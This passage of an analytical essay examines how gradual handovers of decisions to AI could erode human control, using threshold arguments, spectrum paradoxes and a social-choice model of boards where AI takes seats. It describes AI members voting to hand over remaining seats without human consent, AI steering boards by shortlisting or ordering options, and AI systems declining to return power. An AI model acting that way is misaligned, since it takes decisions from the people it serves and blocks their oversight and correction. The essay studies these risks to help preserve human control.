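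He also rejects the idea that a difference matters only if the victim can detect it. If an animal felt many levels of pain but could tell only the slightest from the most severe, moving it from slight to moderate pain would still be bad.

Barnett argues against the claim that one drop never affects a thirsty person's suffering. Ten thousand equally thirsty travellers stand on a staircase, one to a step. The canteen on the first step holds one drop, the canteen on the second holds two, and so on up to a full pint of 10,000 drops. The traveller at the bottom proposes that everyone else move down one step while she moves to the top. If a drop never affects suffering, the 9,999 who move down suffer no more than before and she gains almost a pint, so the move must reduce suffering overall. But there is still one equally thirsty traveller on each step, with the same canteens, so total suffering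 should be unchanged. Repeating the move 10,000 times would return everyone to their original step, even though each move supposedly reduced suffering.

The same reasoning works for offices instead of travellers. Suppose a thousand similar offices have each handed over a different number of kinds of decision to AI, from 1 to 1,000, and the people they serve are much worse off under full automation than under almost none. The last office now takes back all but one kind, and every other office hands over one more. If one more handover never makes anyone worse off, the people served by the last office gain a great deal and nobody loses. Yet there is still exactly one office at each level of automation, so if the offices and the people they serve are alike, at least one handover must do harm. The argument doesn't show which handovers are harmful, and it works without putting numbers on harm.

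In *The Significance of Tiny Contributions*, Carlson, Jedenheim Edling and Johansson say a defender of the harmless drop could reject the premise that a change is an improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. That is a lot to give up, and they think another convincing argument against the harmless drop doesn't use the premise.

Hedden nevertheless rejects Kagan's claim that all collective harm cases are triggering cases. His counterexample relies on parity, where neither of two options is better but they aren't exactly equal, as might be true of pain and money for the self-torturer. Hedden changes the torture machine so that the pain becomes slightly more intense with each switch but alternates between burning and throbbing. A slightly stronger throbbing pain is neither better nor worse than a slightly weaker burning one. No setting is worse than the one before it,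 but the last is far worse than the first.

The right choice for someone at a switch then depends on how to choose between options that are on a par. Under a rule called prospectism, an act is permissible only if it has the highest expected value on at least one acceptable way of filling in the missing rankings. Suppose one of a thousand people has no idea how many of the others will flip their switches. As with Elga's two tickets, flipping gives a 1-in-1,000 chance of agony where not flipping gives the same chance of almost no pain. Flipping is therefore wrong however the missing rankings are filled in.

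Prospectism permits flipping if the person knows exactly how many others will flip. An organisation in the town is unsure how many others will automate, so it is like a person who doesn't know. But the managers of the single agency know exactly how many handovers they have made. If each of their steps trades goods that nobody can rank, this argument gives them no reason to stop.

### Nine hundred quiet steps

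People who have made many handovers without trouble tend to become more confident. Whether that confidence is justified depends on what they believed at the start. Suppose first that the managers are certain there is a threshold, that it is equally likely to be at any of the 1,000 steps, and that they would notice at once if they crossed it. After 900 steps without trouble, the threshold must be among the last 100, so the risk of crossing it at the next handover has risen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and the expected harm of that handover from 1,000 to 10,000.

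If the managers think there is only an even chance that a threshold exists, the evidence affects two estimates at once.

| Quiet steps so far | Risk of the next step if a threshold certainly exists | Risk of the next step if there was an even chance of one | Probability that one exists, from an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 50% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 0.067% | 33% |
| 900 | 1% | 0.091% | 9% |
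| 990 | 10% | 0.099% | 1% |

The figures in the last row are calculated in the same way as those for 900 steps. Out of 1,000 equally likely worlds, 500 have a threshold. Nine hundred quiet steps rule out 450 of those, leaving 550 worlds, 50 of them with a threshold still ahead. The probability that a threshold exists is therefore 50 in 550, about 9 per cent. With 100 steps left, the risk that it is at the next step is one hundredth of that, about 0.09 per cent, nearly double the original 0.05 per cent.

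The expected harm of all the remaining steps together has fallen by more than four-fifths, from 500,000 to about 91,000. But that harm is now spread over only 100 steps, so the next step is almost twice as dangerous as the first was.

The answer depends on one's starting beliefs. If each handover is known to carry an independent 0.1 per cent risk, the next one still carries that risk, however many uneventful steps came before it. Someone who didn't know the rate should lower their estimate of it after 900 uneventful steps.

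Everything so far also assumes that damage shows as soon as the threshold is crossed, which is doubtful for loss of control. The agency that could no longer train specialists after its 351st handover saw nothing wrong at the time. Suppose that a threshold certainly exists but the damage shows only 200 steps later. After 900 steps without visible damage, the managers can rule out only the first 700. The chance that they have already crossed the threshold is two-thirds, and the chance that the next step will cross it is 1 in 300. Checking whether they can still reverse the earlier handovers is therefore more urgent for them than working out the risk of the next one.

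### Applying the argument to handovers

The steps in a series of handovers can carry expected harm even if the series has no sharp threshold. Chappell, in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), argues that either many contributions each make a small difference or a few trigger large changes, and that the expected harm is much the same in both cases. For the agency, losing 1,000 units for certain at every step has the same expected loss as a 1-in-1,000 chance at every step of losing 1,000,000. But this applies only if the handovers can do harm. If officials could always take decisions back cheaply and quickly, and no claimant suffered in the meantime, there would be no loss of 1,000,000 to divide among the steps.

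The argument also assumes that one organisation's choice doesn't change what the others do. If one bank's handover persuades nine rivals to follow, it carries ten steps' worth of risk, an expected harm of 10,000 instead of 1,000. If another bank would automate in its place, holding back would prevent nothing. Hedden's reply to Budolfson relies on a related kind of independence, since no chicken producer controls world production and none is likely to care much about world demand. Governments might act differently. A regulator who could be sure residents were safe with 500 automated organisations, and enforced that limit, would bring the expected harm of the first 500 handovers close to zero.

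Whoever does the calculation must count the harm to everyone, not just the share that falls on the organisation taking the step. They must count the benefits just as fully, including the benefit of avoiding the risks of leaving people in charge. Suppose a handover saves 700 units and carries an expected harm of 1,000. Suppose also that officials working without the system have a 1-in-2,000 chance of missing a safety defect that would do 1,000,000 units of harm. Keeping them in charge then has an expected harm of 500. Counting that harm turns the handover from a net loss of 300 units into a net gain of 200, provided the system wouldn't miss the defect itself.

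The figures in these examples are invented, and the real ones are hard to estimate. If two managers differ tenfold about how bad a loss of control would be, or about how likely a threshold is, but agree about everything else, their estimates of the expected harm of each step will also differ tenfold. Kagan's customer has an easier task, since most people have a rough idea of how much a chicken suffers and how much they enjoy eating one.

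## From torture to a mild pain: when every step looks like an improvement

Judging a handover by its expected harm assumes that people can rank the possible results consistently. The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels doubt that they always can. They rely on the spectrum argument, which describes a series of options where each seems better than the one before but the last seems worse than the first, or the reverse.

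Carlson's *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* quotes an example from Rachels about one person's pain. Outcome A is a year of excruciating agony. Outcome B is 100 years of slightly less intense pain, and outcome C is 10,000 years of pain slightly less intense than that. The duration grows a hundredfold with each letter, until Z is mild pain lasting 10⁵⁰ years. Each step seems to make things worse, because a slight relief hardly makes up for a hundred times as many years of pain, yet Z seems better than A.

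Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, reduces the argument to three premises:

- **Finite Spectrum:** a finite series of pains leads from torture down to a sore hangnail, and neighbouring pains differ only slightly in intensity.
- **Tradeoffs:** however long a pain lasts, a slightly milder pain is worse if it lasts long enough.
- **Transitivity:** "worse than" carries over along a chain, so if each pain in a series is worse than the one before, the last is worse than the first.

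Together they imply that some number of years with a sore hangnail would be worse than two years of torture, which many people find incredible.

Quinn's self-torturer also has cyclic preferences, but he cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Much of the criticism of him is that his comparisons miss real differences. In Pummer's case, the sufferer can just barely notice each step and the change in duration is obvious, so more careful measurement wouldn't help.

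### Ten doublings of wealth

A similar series for AI could run in the opposite direction. Suppose a society hands decisions over to AI in ten steps, each of which doubles its wealth and lowers human control by 10 points out of 100. It starts in state 0 with 1 unit of wealth and 100 points of control, has 32 units and 50 points in state 5, and ends in state 10 with 1,024 units and no control. Nobody can measure control on such a scale, but the numbers make the conflict easy to follow.

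Many people might accept any one of these steps if they considered it alone, since it makes everyone twice as rich. Many of them would also prefer state 0 to state 10. Those judgements lead to a contradiction:

1. State 1 is better than state 0.
2. State 2 is better than state 1.
3. Each later state, up to state 10, is also better than the one before it.
4. By transitivity, lines 1 and 2 imply that state 2 is better than state 0.
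5. State 3 is better than state 2, so by transitivity it is also better than state 0.
6. Seven more uses of transitivity show that state 10 is better than state 0.
7. State 0 is better than state 10.
8. Lines 6 and 7 can't both be true.

The puzzle about the agency with 1,000 kinds of decision relied on the vague word "acceptable", but this argument contains no vague word. Anyone who rejects its conclusion must also reject transitivity, line 7, or the claim that every step is an improvement.

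### Giving up transitivity

Rachels (1998) rejects transitivity. He thinks that pains of enormously different intensity differ in kind, so comparing A with Z differs from comparing A with B in more than scale. Something similar could be true of control. In states 4 and 5, people and machines share the decisions, and state 5 is twice as rich. State 0, however, governs itself, whereas state 10 doesn't. Temkin is more cautious. Pummer quotes his 2012 book, in which he is reluctant to give up either transitivity or the judgements that conflict with it, and calls the hope of reconciling them easily "a fool's quest".

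Temkin also defends the view that how good something is can depend on what it is compared with. In *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, Handfield argues that this view gives very limited support to intransitivity, because transitivity could still hold on the view's most plausible readings.

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, describes another problem with circular rankings. Suppose that state 5 is better than state 0, state 10 is better than state 5, and state 0 is better than state 10. Two countries, A and B, don't affect each other. In the first world, A is in state 0 and B is in state 10. In the second, A is in state 10 and B is in state 5. The first world seems better, because each country is in a better state there than in the second. But the second world seems better too, because both worlds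 have one country in state 10, and the other country is in state 5 rather than state 0. Anyone who accepts the circular ranking must therefore give up the idea that improving each part improves the whole.

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, Nebel (2018) builds series that combine good and bad experiences. He argues that opponents of transitivity would have to say that something good is worse than something that isn't good, which he considers impossible.

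Pummer objects that giving up transitivity doesn't remove the puzzle. His version of the argument compares every pain with the original two years of torture instead of with its neighbour. Applied to the handover, it starts from the claims that state 1 is better than state 0, and that if some state is better than state 0, so is a state with slightly less control and enough extra wealth. Applying the second claim repeatedly leads to a state with no control that is better than state 0, without using transitivity. Pummer thinks anyone who accepts that enough extra wealth makes up for a slight loss of control between neighbouring states should accept the same in comparisons with state 0. Temkin could reply that different comparisons bring in different considerations, but then he would have to explain why a slight loss matters so much more in one comparison than in the other.

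If transitivity fails, a decision-maker who compares only neighbours can judge every step correctly and still end up somewhere worse than the start. Comparing every state with state 0 doesn't settle the choice either, because every state is worse than some other, including state 0, which is worse than state 1. Handfield (2013), in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, thinks such a view would probably make it doubtful whether we can reason about what to do at all. *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology* argues, more optimistically, that there are several ways to identify the best option in a spectrum, whether or not betterness is transitive. But these methods require looking at the whole spectrum.

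### The money pump

Bentham's Bulldog also argues for transitivity from the money pump. In this scenario, a trader charges someone with cyclic preferences a small fee for each exchange until that person is back where they started, and then the trader begins again.

In the handover, the trader could be an AI supplier that charges a small fee for each of the ten steps. At state 10 it offers to restore state 0 for an eleventh fee. The society prefers state 0 to state 10, so it accepts and ends up where it started, having paid eleven fees.

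The society could protect itself by refusing the first step because it can foresee the rest. Bentham's Bulldog replies that all such defences make the decision to accept a trade depend either on past choices or on later offers. He finds it hard to believe that a trade could be worse merely because it leads to further trades one would rationally want to make. Pummer accepts transitivity but thinks that arguments of this kind fail to establish it.

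Foresight seems a reasonable defence in a handover, because the people who take step 1 may not be the ones who decide about step 6. By then, AI systems will make half the decisions. A government might decline step 1 because it doesn't trust whoever will be choosing later, even if it doesn't think that having more options is bad.

The pump would also probably stop after one round. In state 10 nobody has enough control left to buy the return to state 0, and the supplier may be unable to provide it. For the society, endless fees are therefore less of a danger than paying ten and then being stuck in a state it likes less than the one it started in.

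### Accepting the last state

Some philosophers accept transitivity and every step, and so accept the surprising conclusion. Bentham's Bulldog argues for this view with a hot water example. It is worse for 100 people to boil in water at 199.99 degrees than for one person to boil at 200, and worse still for 10,000 people to be in water at 199.98. After 10,000 such steps, the water is at 100 degrees and the number of people is a 1 followed by 20,000 zeros. If every step makes things worse, then by transitivity it is worse for that many people to be in uncomfortable water than for one person to boil.

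He thinks we resist this because we misjudge large numbers. People will pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. The philosopher John Broome similarly argues that nobody has reliable intuitions about tens of billions of people.

Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, accepts for the sake of argument that we can't imagine very large numbers, and extrapolates from numbers we can imagine. Two years of torture seem worse than 4 years of hangnail pain, and worse than 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 years of it. Many people feel no less sure at 128 years than at 4. Pummer argues that if we would change our minds at some length of time, we should become less sure as we approach it. He infers that if we could imagine any length of hangnail pain, however long, we would still think the torture worse. This is some evidence, but not strong evidence, because if we would change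 our minds at a trillion years, going from 4 years to 128 would bring us hardly any closer, and we might not notice our confidence falling.

Doubts about large numbers matter less in the handover example. Pummer grants that most of us have a decent grasp of numbers under 1,000, and 1,024 is only just above that. People may still misjudge state 10, because nobody has lived in a rich society without human control.

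On this response, the decision-maker can safely compare neighbours and should take all ten steps. But each step must be judged correctly, which depends partly on what "wealth" means. If nobody controls the machines, there may be no guarantee that the 1,024 units will keep reaching people, as in the absolute disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Someone who judges that each step doubles the wealth people can use has assumed that it will keep reaching them.

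### Holding that some step is worse

Another response is that at least one of the ten steps makes things worse. *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example* explains why people might miss this. It attributes the circular preferences in the pain series partly to a shortcut that also seems to mislead the self-torturer, which is ignoring a dimension on which two options are nearly alike. Having 50 points of control seems much like having 40, while 64 units of wealth are obviously more than 32, so someone using the shortcut ignores control in all ten steps and counts it only when comparing state 0 with state 10.

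Rejecting a step is easy if each extra unit of wealth matters less the more one has. Suppose that wealth *w* is worth 10 × (1 − 1/*w*) units of value, so that no fortune is worth more than 10 units, and that every ten points of control are worth 2 units.

| State | Wealth | Value of wealth | Value of lost control | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.5 | 4 | 3.5 |
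| 3 | 8 | 8.75 | 6 | 2.75 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9.99 | 20 | −10.01 |

The third step is a mistake. A decision-maker who weighs both dimensions correctly will refuse it and stop at state 2, even if they compare only neighbouring states, so comparing neighbours doesn't cause the problem here.

A defender of the spectrum argument can offer more wealth for each loss of control. Temkin assumed that a slightly milder pain is worse than the original if it lasts twice as long, and added that anyone who doubted this could make it last three, five or ten times as long. In the example, becoming five times as rich instead of twice as rich would exactly make up for the third loss of control. But the society would then have 20 units of wealth, worth 9.5, and no amount of extra wealth could make up for the fourth loss, because it could add at most 0.5 and the loss subtracts 2.

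Pummer considers the corresponding view about pain, on which extra years of pain matter less and less, and finds it very implausible. He uses an example from Caspar Hare. You are about to die, and a coin toss will decide whether you first suffer years of pain. You can arrange to eat a candy bar if the coin spares you the pain, but then the pain will last many times longer if it doesn't. Almost everyone would refuse the candy bar. But if extra years of pain eventually hardly mattered, you should accept it once the original pain was long enough. The view that a thousandth mansion adds little to a life has no such strange implication, so the objection has much less force against someone who rejects a step in the handover.

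It regains some force if the handovers bring something whose value doesn't level off, such as saving lives. Suppose every step saves ten times as many people as the one before. Someone who says that no number of lives would justify the step from 50 points of control to 49.99 accepts what Pummer calls hypersensitivity, where a slight difference of one kind makes a radical difference of another. One of his examples is a person who deserves hell instead of heaven for uttering one more mild obscenity. He finds hypersensitivity deeply puzzling, and argues that people who keep transitivity and reject Tradeoffs are committed to it.

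The ten-step series gives them a way out, since ten points out of 100 isn't a slight loss. It could mean losing the ability to overrule the machines. Pummer's *Sorites on What Matters* also distinguishes hypersensitivity from cases in which a small change causes bigger ones. Taking a brick from the middle of a building may bring the whole building down, and it isn't puzzling that the brick matters so much. If losing a few more trained officials means that nobody can ever reverse the earlier handovers, then the step that loses them is sharply worse for an ordinary causal reason. The puzzle returns only if someone stipulates that each state will keep exactly the same wealth and control forever, which nothing guarantees in real handovers.

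Refusing every trade also has a drawback. Bentham's Bulldog repeats an argument by the philosopher Michael Huemer about the risk of torture, and a similar argument applies to control. If no amount of wealth or lives saved could make up for losing control, it seems that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing it should outweigh any benefit that doesn't reduce the risk. Few people would run a country that way. So the decision-maker needs to decide how much benefit would justify a small loss of control or a small risk of losing it, even if that amount rises steeply as less control remains.

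### Whether this is only another heap

Derek Parfit thought it was a mistake to answer a spectrum argument the way one answers the heap, because each step in a spectrum argument is supposed to make things better or worse, while each step in the heap argument is supposed to make no difference.

Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, shows that Parfit's reply isn't enough. He says that one pleasure "outdoes" another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has a greater total intensity over time. In a series of slightly weaker but much longer pleasures, each seems to outdo the one before. Yet a barely noticeable pleasure can't outdo an ecstatic one, however long it lasts, because it is never ecstatic. The chain breaks where "ecstatic" stops applying, and "ecstatic" is vague. So vagueness can explain at least one spectrum argument whose steps are all supposed to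 make a difference, though Thomas leaves open how many others it explains.

In *Sorites on What Matters*, Pummer agrees that the two kinds of argument can have the same structure, but argues that they need different answers. When a pile has 50 grains, "heap" and "not a heap" may be two descriptions of the same sand. But one state being better than another and its not being better seem to be two different possibilities, even if nobody can say which is the case. Saying that the break has no definite place doesn't make hypersensitivity more plausible either. Pummer compares this with the claim that, of a hundred worlds exactly alike in every natural respect, 99 are very good and one isn't good at all. Adding that it is indeterminate which one isn't good wouldn't make the claim easier to believe.

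This seems right about control itself. Whether to move to 50 points is not a question about words, even if whether people are "in control" there may be. But Williams's donor, choosing between art and the homeless, suggests that some questions about value may have no definite answer. If there is no fact about how much control is worth in money, "state 6 is better than state 5" may be as unsettled as "50 grains make a heap".

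### Neighbours that nobody can rank

Two options are incommensurable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses the term, when neither is better and they aren't equally good. If states 5 and 6 are incommensurable, line 3 of the derivation fails and the contradiction disappears, and nobody has to say that state 6 is worse. The same happens if it is vague which of the two is better. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, argues that incommensurability may be this kind of vagueness.

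Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, find that both replies work formally but are harder to accept than their defenders have admitted. To block the usual argument, the incommensurability or vagueness has to be what they call radical. In the handover, it wouldn't be enough to say that nobody can rank a doubling of wealth against ten points of control, because the other side could offer a billion times the wealth. One would have to say that no amount of wealth would make the step a definite improvement. Pummer thinks the corresponding claim about pain is only slightly more plausible than the claim that the milder pain is always better, however long it lasts.

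Thomas adds that incommensurability alone doesn't explain why the step looked like an improvement to almost everyone if neither state is better. He suggests that "the next state is better" may be nearly true at every step, meaning that it is true on nearly all acceptable ways of making "better" precise. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) propose that some options are only "almost better" than their predecessors, a relation that isn't transitive. They compare this with Condorcet's paradox, in which majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

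Suppose a committee of ten votes on ten steps, each of which doubles wealth and hands more decisions to AI. Every member gains 1 unit from each doubling, but each also loses 20 units at a different step. One can't bear to lose the courts to AI, another the army, another the schools. Each step passes by nine votes to one. At the end every member has gained 10 units and lost 20, so all ten would rather be back in state 0. The members can also stand for ten reasonable ways for one person to weigh wealth against control. Each step is then an improvement on nine of the ten weighings, but the whole series is a loss on all of them.

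Handfield (2013) suggests that when options are incommensurable, it is reasonable to favour the status quo. Someone comparing neighbouring options would then take each step that is clearly an improvement and stop at the first that isn't. Under this rule the committee would not take even the first step, because it crosses somebody's red line. The rule also protects whatever state already exists. If a previous government has gone to state 7, the rule counts against going back to state 6, because only the member whose red line lay at the seventh step would gain, and the other nine would each lose some wealth.

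Comparing each state with state 0 as well as with its neighbour would give the committee more information. State 4 beats state 0 by six votes to four, because four members have seen their red lines crossed. State 5 ties with state 0, and state 6 loses to it by six votes to four, even though the committee approved the sixth step by nine votes to one.

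## A board whose seats pass to AI: a model with an exact threshold

The committee of ten that approved every doubling of wealth kept all its members throughout, but in a real handover AI systems may join the voting group or replace people in it. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) study this for RAND, an American policy research organisation, in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences or votes into a joint decision, to try to identify the point beyond which a shift of power from people to AI could become irreversible.

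### Groups that can settle a decision

A coalition is any subset of a group, whether or not its members have agreed to work together. *Decisive coalitions and coherence properties* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2009) sets out the standard definition of a decisive coalition. For every pair of options, if all the coalition's members rank one above the other, the whole group must do so too, whatever everyone else wants. A minimal coalition is a decisive one that stops being decisive if any member leaves.

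Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition, including how many of their members are people. They also describe three ways for AI to reduce human agency. An organisation can remove people from its decisions, or it can give AI systems a say alongside them. The third way, which they call AI agenda control, is for AI systems to shape which options reach the people who decide.

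### Nine seats

This hypothetical example doesn't come from the RAND report. A board has nine seats, five votes pass a motion, and AI systems take over the seats one at a time. Any five members form a minimal coalition, so there are 126 minimal coalitions.

| AI seats | Minimal coalitions of people only | Mixed | AI only | How often the AI seats settle the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 126 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
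| 1 | 56 | 70 | 0 | 27% |
| 2 | 21 | 105 | 0 | 55% |
| 3 | 6 | 120 | 0 | 78% |
| 4 | 1 | 125 | 0 | 94% |
| 5 | 0 | 125 | 1 | 100% |
| 6 | 0 | 120 | 6 | 100% |

With four AI seats, the five remaining people can still pass any motion they all support. With five AI seats, the four remaining people can't pass a motion alone, and the AI systems can pass one that all four oppose. So people lose the power to decide alone exactly when the fifth seat passes to AI. This boundary follows from the voting rule, so finding it doesn't require intuitions about the word "control".

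Handing over the first four seats still weakens people's control of the board. The number of winning coalitions that consist only of people falls by more than half when the first seat changes hands. The minimum size of a winning coalition stays at five throughout, so measuring it would not reveal this loss. That size would fall if the board abolished seats instead, to four with seven directors and to one with a single director.

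The last column assumes that the AI systems always vote together and that each person is equally likely to vote either way. The first AI member settles the vote 27 per cent of the time, as often as the person it replaced. The second adds another 27 points because the two systems vote as a block. The fifth crosses the exact threshold but adds only 6 points, so on these assumptions it changes the AI systems' practical influence less than any earlier step.

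These results depend heavily on those assumptions. If the people on the board nearly always agree with one another, the AI seats rarely decide a vote until there are five of them, and the fifth then makes a very large difference. If the AI systems come from different suppliers and often disagree, they have less influence than the table shows.

Each handover can also make the next one easier. If the board fills its own seats by the same vote and AI members always favour another handover, the first handover needs the consent of five people, the second needs four, and the fifth needs only one. After that, the AI members can vote to hand over the remaining seats without any person's consent.

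### A more cautious voting rule

A cautious board might require six votes out of nine, which creates two thresholds. Once AI systems hold four seats, they can block any motion, so the five remaining people can no longer pass one alone. Once they hold six, they can pass a motion even if all three remaining people vote against it. With four or five AI seats, neither side can pass a motion without a vote from the other.

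This rule may not protect people as the board intended. If giving a seat back to a person also takes six votes, people lose the power to do that at the fourth AI seat, one seat earlier than under a simple majority.

The board could use different voting rules for giving a seat to an AI system and taking it back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes asymmetrical rules that make one option the default, as when a jury presumes a defendant innocent. The board could, for example, require six votes to give a seat and only four to take it back. People could then reverse the handovers until AI systems held six seats.

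At least one board already has an AI member with a vote. Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, introduced this member, called SKAI, in *First in the Region* (2025). The fund's *Board of Directors* lists seven people alongside it, including the prime minister, who chairs the board. If the board decides by a simple majority of its eight members, five of the seven people can pass anything without SKAI, and its vote matters only when exactly four of them are in favour. But the fund also uses SKAI to analyse regulations and the board's decisions since 2008, and that analysis could influence the directors even when they don't need its vote.

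### Influence without a seat

An AI system can settle the result without any vote at all. Nine people must decide how to clear a backlog of appeals, and they can hire more staff, simplify the rules or cap the number of appeals. They split into three equal groups:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Staff | Rules | Cap |
| 4–6 | Rules | Cap | Staff |
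| 7–9 | Cap | Staff | Rules |

Six members prefer more staff to simpler rules, six prefer simpler rules to a cap, and six prefer a cap to more staff, an example of Condorcet's paradox. An AI system that prepares the papers and shortlists two of the options can therefore determine which one the board adopts. The board hires staff if the choice is between staff and rules, simplifies the rules if it is between rules and a cap, and imposes a cap if it is between a cap and staff. The winning option gets six votes to three in each case, which is enough even under the stricter rule.

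The system needn't leave out any option if it can set the order of voting. When the board first votes on two options and then votes between the winner and the third, the third always wins.

Control over the order works this way only because the preferences run in a circle. If a majority preferred simpler rules to each of the other options, that option would win in any order as long as everyone voted sincerely. The AI system could stop it from winning only by leaving it out altogether, and a director who noticed could propose it again. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms, because people wouldn't know about the options that the AI had excluded. The system could have this effect without seeking power, for example by dropping every option that costs more than last year's budget.

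People have always been able to do this to boards. Directors meet only periodically and depend heavily on what managers tell them, as Jørgensen (2026) points out in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*. She expects AI to reduce this disadvantage by helping directors analyse more and ask better questions. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that boards already use AI to summarise papers, rehearse meetings and challenge management, often without a formal policy. A director who asks an assistant what the managers left out may gain influence, though probably less if the managers used the same assistant to write the board papers.

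### What a count of votes leaves out

In the backlog example, people hold all nine seats, so every minimal coalition consists only of people. Anyone who measured power by counting votes would find nothing wrong. The difficulty goes back to the usual starting point of social choice theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that the problem the economist Kenneth Arrow addressed in the field's best-known theorem arises only after somebody has fixed the options and the voters.

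The model can include agenda control by counting the options that never reached the vote. If the AI system can exclude an option and nobody can put it back, even nine directors who all want that option can't get it. No coalition is then decisive over the full set of options unless it includes the system that draws up the shortlist. This adds another exact threshold, the moment when directors lose the right to add an option themselves.

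The boundary is exact only because an option is either excluded or not. A system can also make an option a little less likely to win without excluding it, by putting it on page 40, describing it in one sentence or giving it a pessimistic cost estimate. No formal rule determines how much of this influence amounts to choosing for the board. The directors might follow the system's recommendations 70 per cent of the time, then 71 per cent, and so on. So "in control" is still vague, although the voting rule seemed to make it exact, because it can be unclear who is choosing.

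### The end state

Moon and Boudreaux also identify a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. They suggest using this state as a reference point, so that organisations can monitor how far away from it they are.

Power can become this concentrated without any AI. Arrow's conditions require, roughly, that a voting rule works for any preferences, respects unanimous ones, and ranks two options only by how people rank those two. Bossert and Suzumura explain that if such a rule always gives a finite group a consistent ranking of at least three options, one person must be decisive alone, which makes that person a dictator. Under a weaker requirement of consistency, the members shared by any two decisive coalitions must themselves form a decisive coalition. In a finite group, there is then one smallest decisive coalition, whose members belong to all the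 others. Majority voting avoids this because its rankings sometimes form a cycle, as the board's did over its backlog.

The end state is exactly defined, but whether an organisation has reached it can depend on how its members are counted. If nine AI systems each hold a separate vote, there are still 126 minimal coalitions, although no person has any say. If copies of one system hold five seats and count as a single member, that member can decide alone, so the board reaches the end state at the fifth seat. A board of nine people that requires unanimity also has a single minimal coalition, the whole board. Nobody would call that a loss of human agency, so the end state is worrying only if people are missing from the coalition.

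The end state may also come too late to be a useful alarm. In the agency with 1,000 kinds of decision, one AI system could decide everything except parking permits. No single coalition would be decisive for all choices until step 1,000, but almost everyone would agree that officials had lost control long before then. The end state works better as a measure of distance, since an agency that has handed over 700 kinds of decision is closer to it than one that has handed over 70.

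### When every delegation makes sense

In the interview, Boudreaux argues that each decision to delegate may make perfect sense even though thousands or millions of them together lead to a situation where "no human is really deciding anything". He also warns that there may be no clear, dramatic moment when people lose their agency.

The nine-seat board is a partial counterexample. The loss of one particular seat ends the power of a united group of people to pass a motion, and a director who knows the voting rule can identify that seat in advance and refuse to give it up. The threshold isn't arbitrary either, because there is an argument for simple majority rule. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for two options, it is the only rule that gives a result for any pattern of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and always responds to a change of votes in an option's favour.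 It is harder to justify requiring six votes rather than seven.

Boudreaux's point still holds for what the voting rule doesn't cover. His suggested warning signs are how often people override an AI recommendation, how long they have to decide, and whether the AI handles one task or many. The first two change by degrees, and the first is hard to interpret. If directors reject 10 per cent of recommendations one year and 2 per cent a few years later, the system may have improved or the directors may have stopped checking. The board could find out by planting recommendations it knows are bad and counting how many the directors reject.

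### A minimum number of people

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in high-stakes fields such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. The minimum would depend on what legitimacy and reversibility require in each field.

The nine-seat board could require five votes to pass a motion, at least three of them from people. AI systems could then never pass a motion alone. If they held six seats, a motion would need the votes of all three people, and if they held seven, no motion could pass, so the rule also effectively caps AI at six seats. The rule gives up May's requirement to treat all voters alike, which is reasonable here because its purpose is to treat people and machines differently.

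In the model, a board has a clear reason to require at least one human vote, since without it AI systems can decide alone. It has no comparable reason to require three instead of two or four. Requiring more people makes it less likely that a single careless or dependent director will approve everything, but that benefit grows gradually, with no exact threshold, so the board has to use judgement in deciding how many to require beyond the first.

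A minimum number of human votes also can't ensure that people do any deciding. Three directors who approve every recommendation within a minute would satisfy it. The minimum limits agenda control only a little, because people still choose from the options that reach them. Jørgensen reports that 49 per cent of directors are reviewing which board decisions should stay human-led. Reserving whole decisions for people might do more than a minimum, provided people also prepare the options.

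### Taking the seats back

Boudreaux gives three reasons why the end state would be irreversible. Two of them, lost skills and the cost of removing embedded AI systems, resemble the usual explanations of why people couldn't reverse earlier handovers. The third is that the AI systems in control would have to agree to return power, and they might not.

Only the need for the AI members' agreement has a sharp threshold. On the nine-seat board under a simple majority, that need begins with the fifth AI seat. It also requires that nobody outside the board can replace its members, and shareholders usually can. People's skills and the difficulty of removing AI change gradually and don't depend on who holds the seats. A board of nine people could become unable to work without AI, and a board with six AI members might still have experienced people ready to return. An organisation could therefore cross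 the formal threshold long before or long after it comes to depend on AI in practice.

Like the earlier definition of a catastrophe for the agency, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss of influence as permanent disempowerment only if people have permanently lost every realistic way to regain it. By this standard, losing the fifth seat isn't permanent disempowerment as long as shareholders can still dismiss the board and replace it with competent people. That safeguard weakens if the shareholders also vote through AI systems.

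Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the necessary expertise, institutional knowledge and forums for deliberation. A board could test this by preparing and taking one quarter's decisions without AI and comparing the results with earlier quarters. The test would reveal lost skills that don't show up in a count of votes, though one successful quarter wouldn't prove that people could manage without AI for years.

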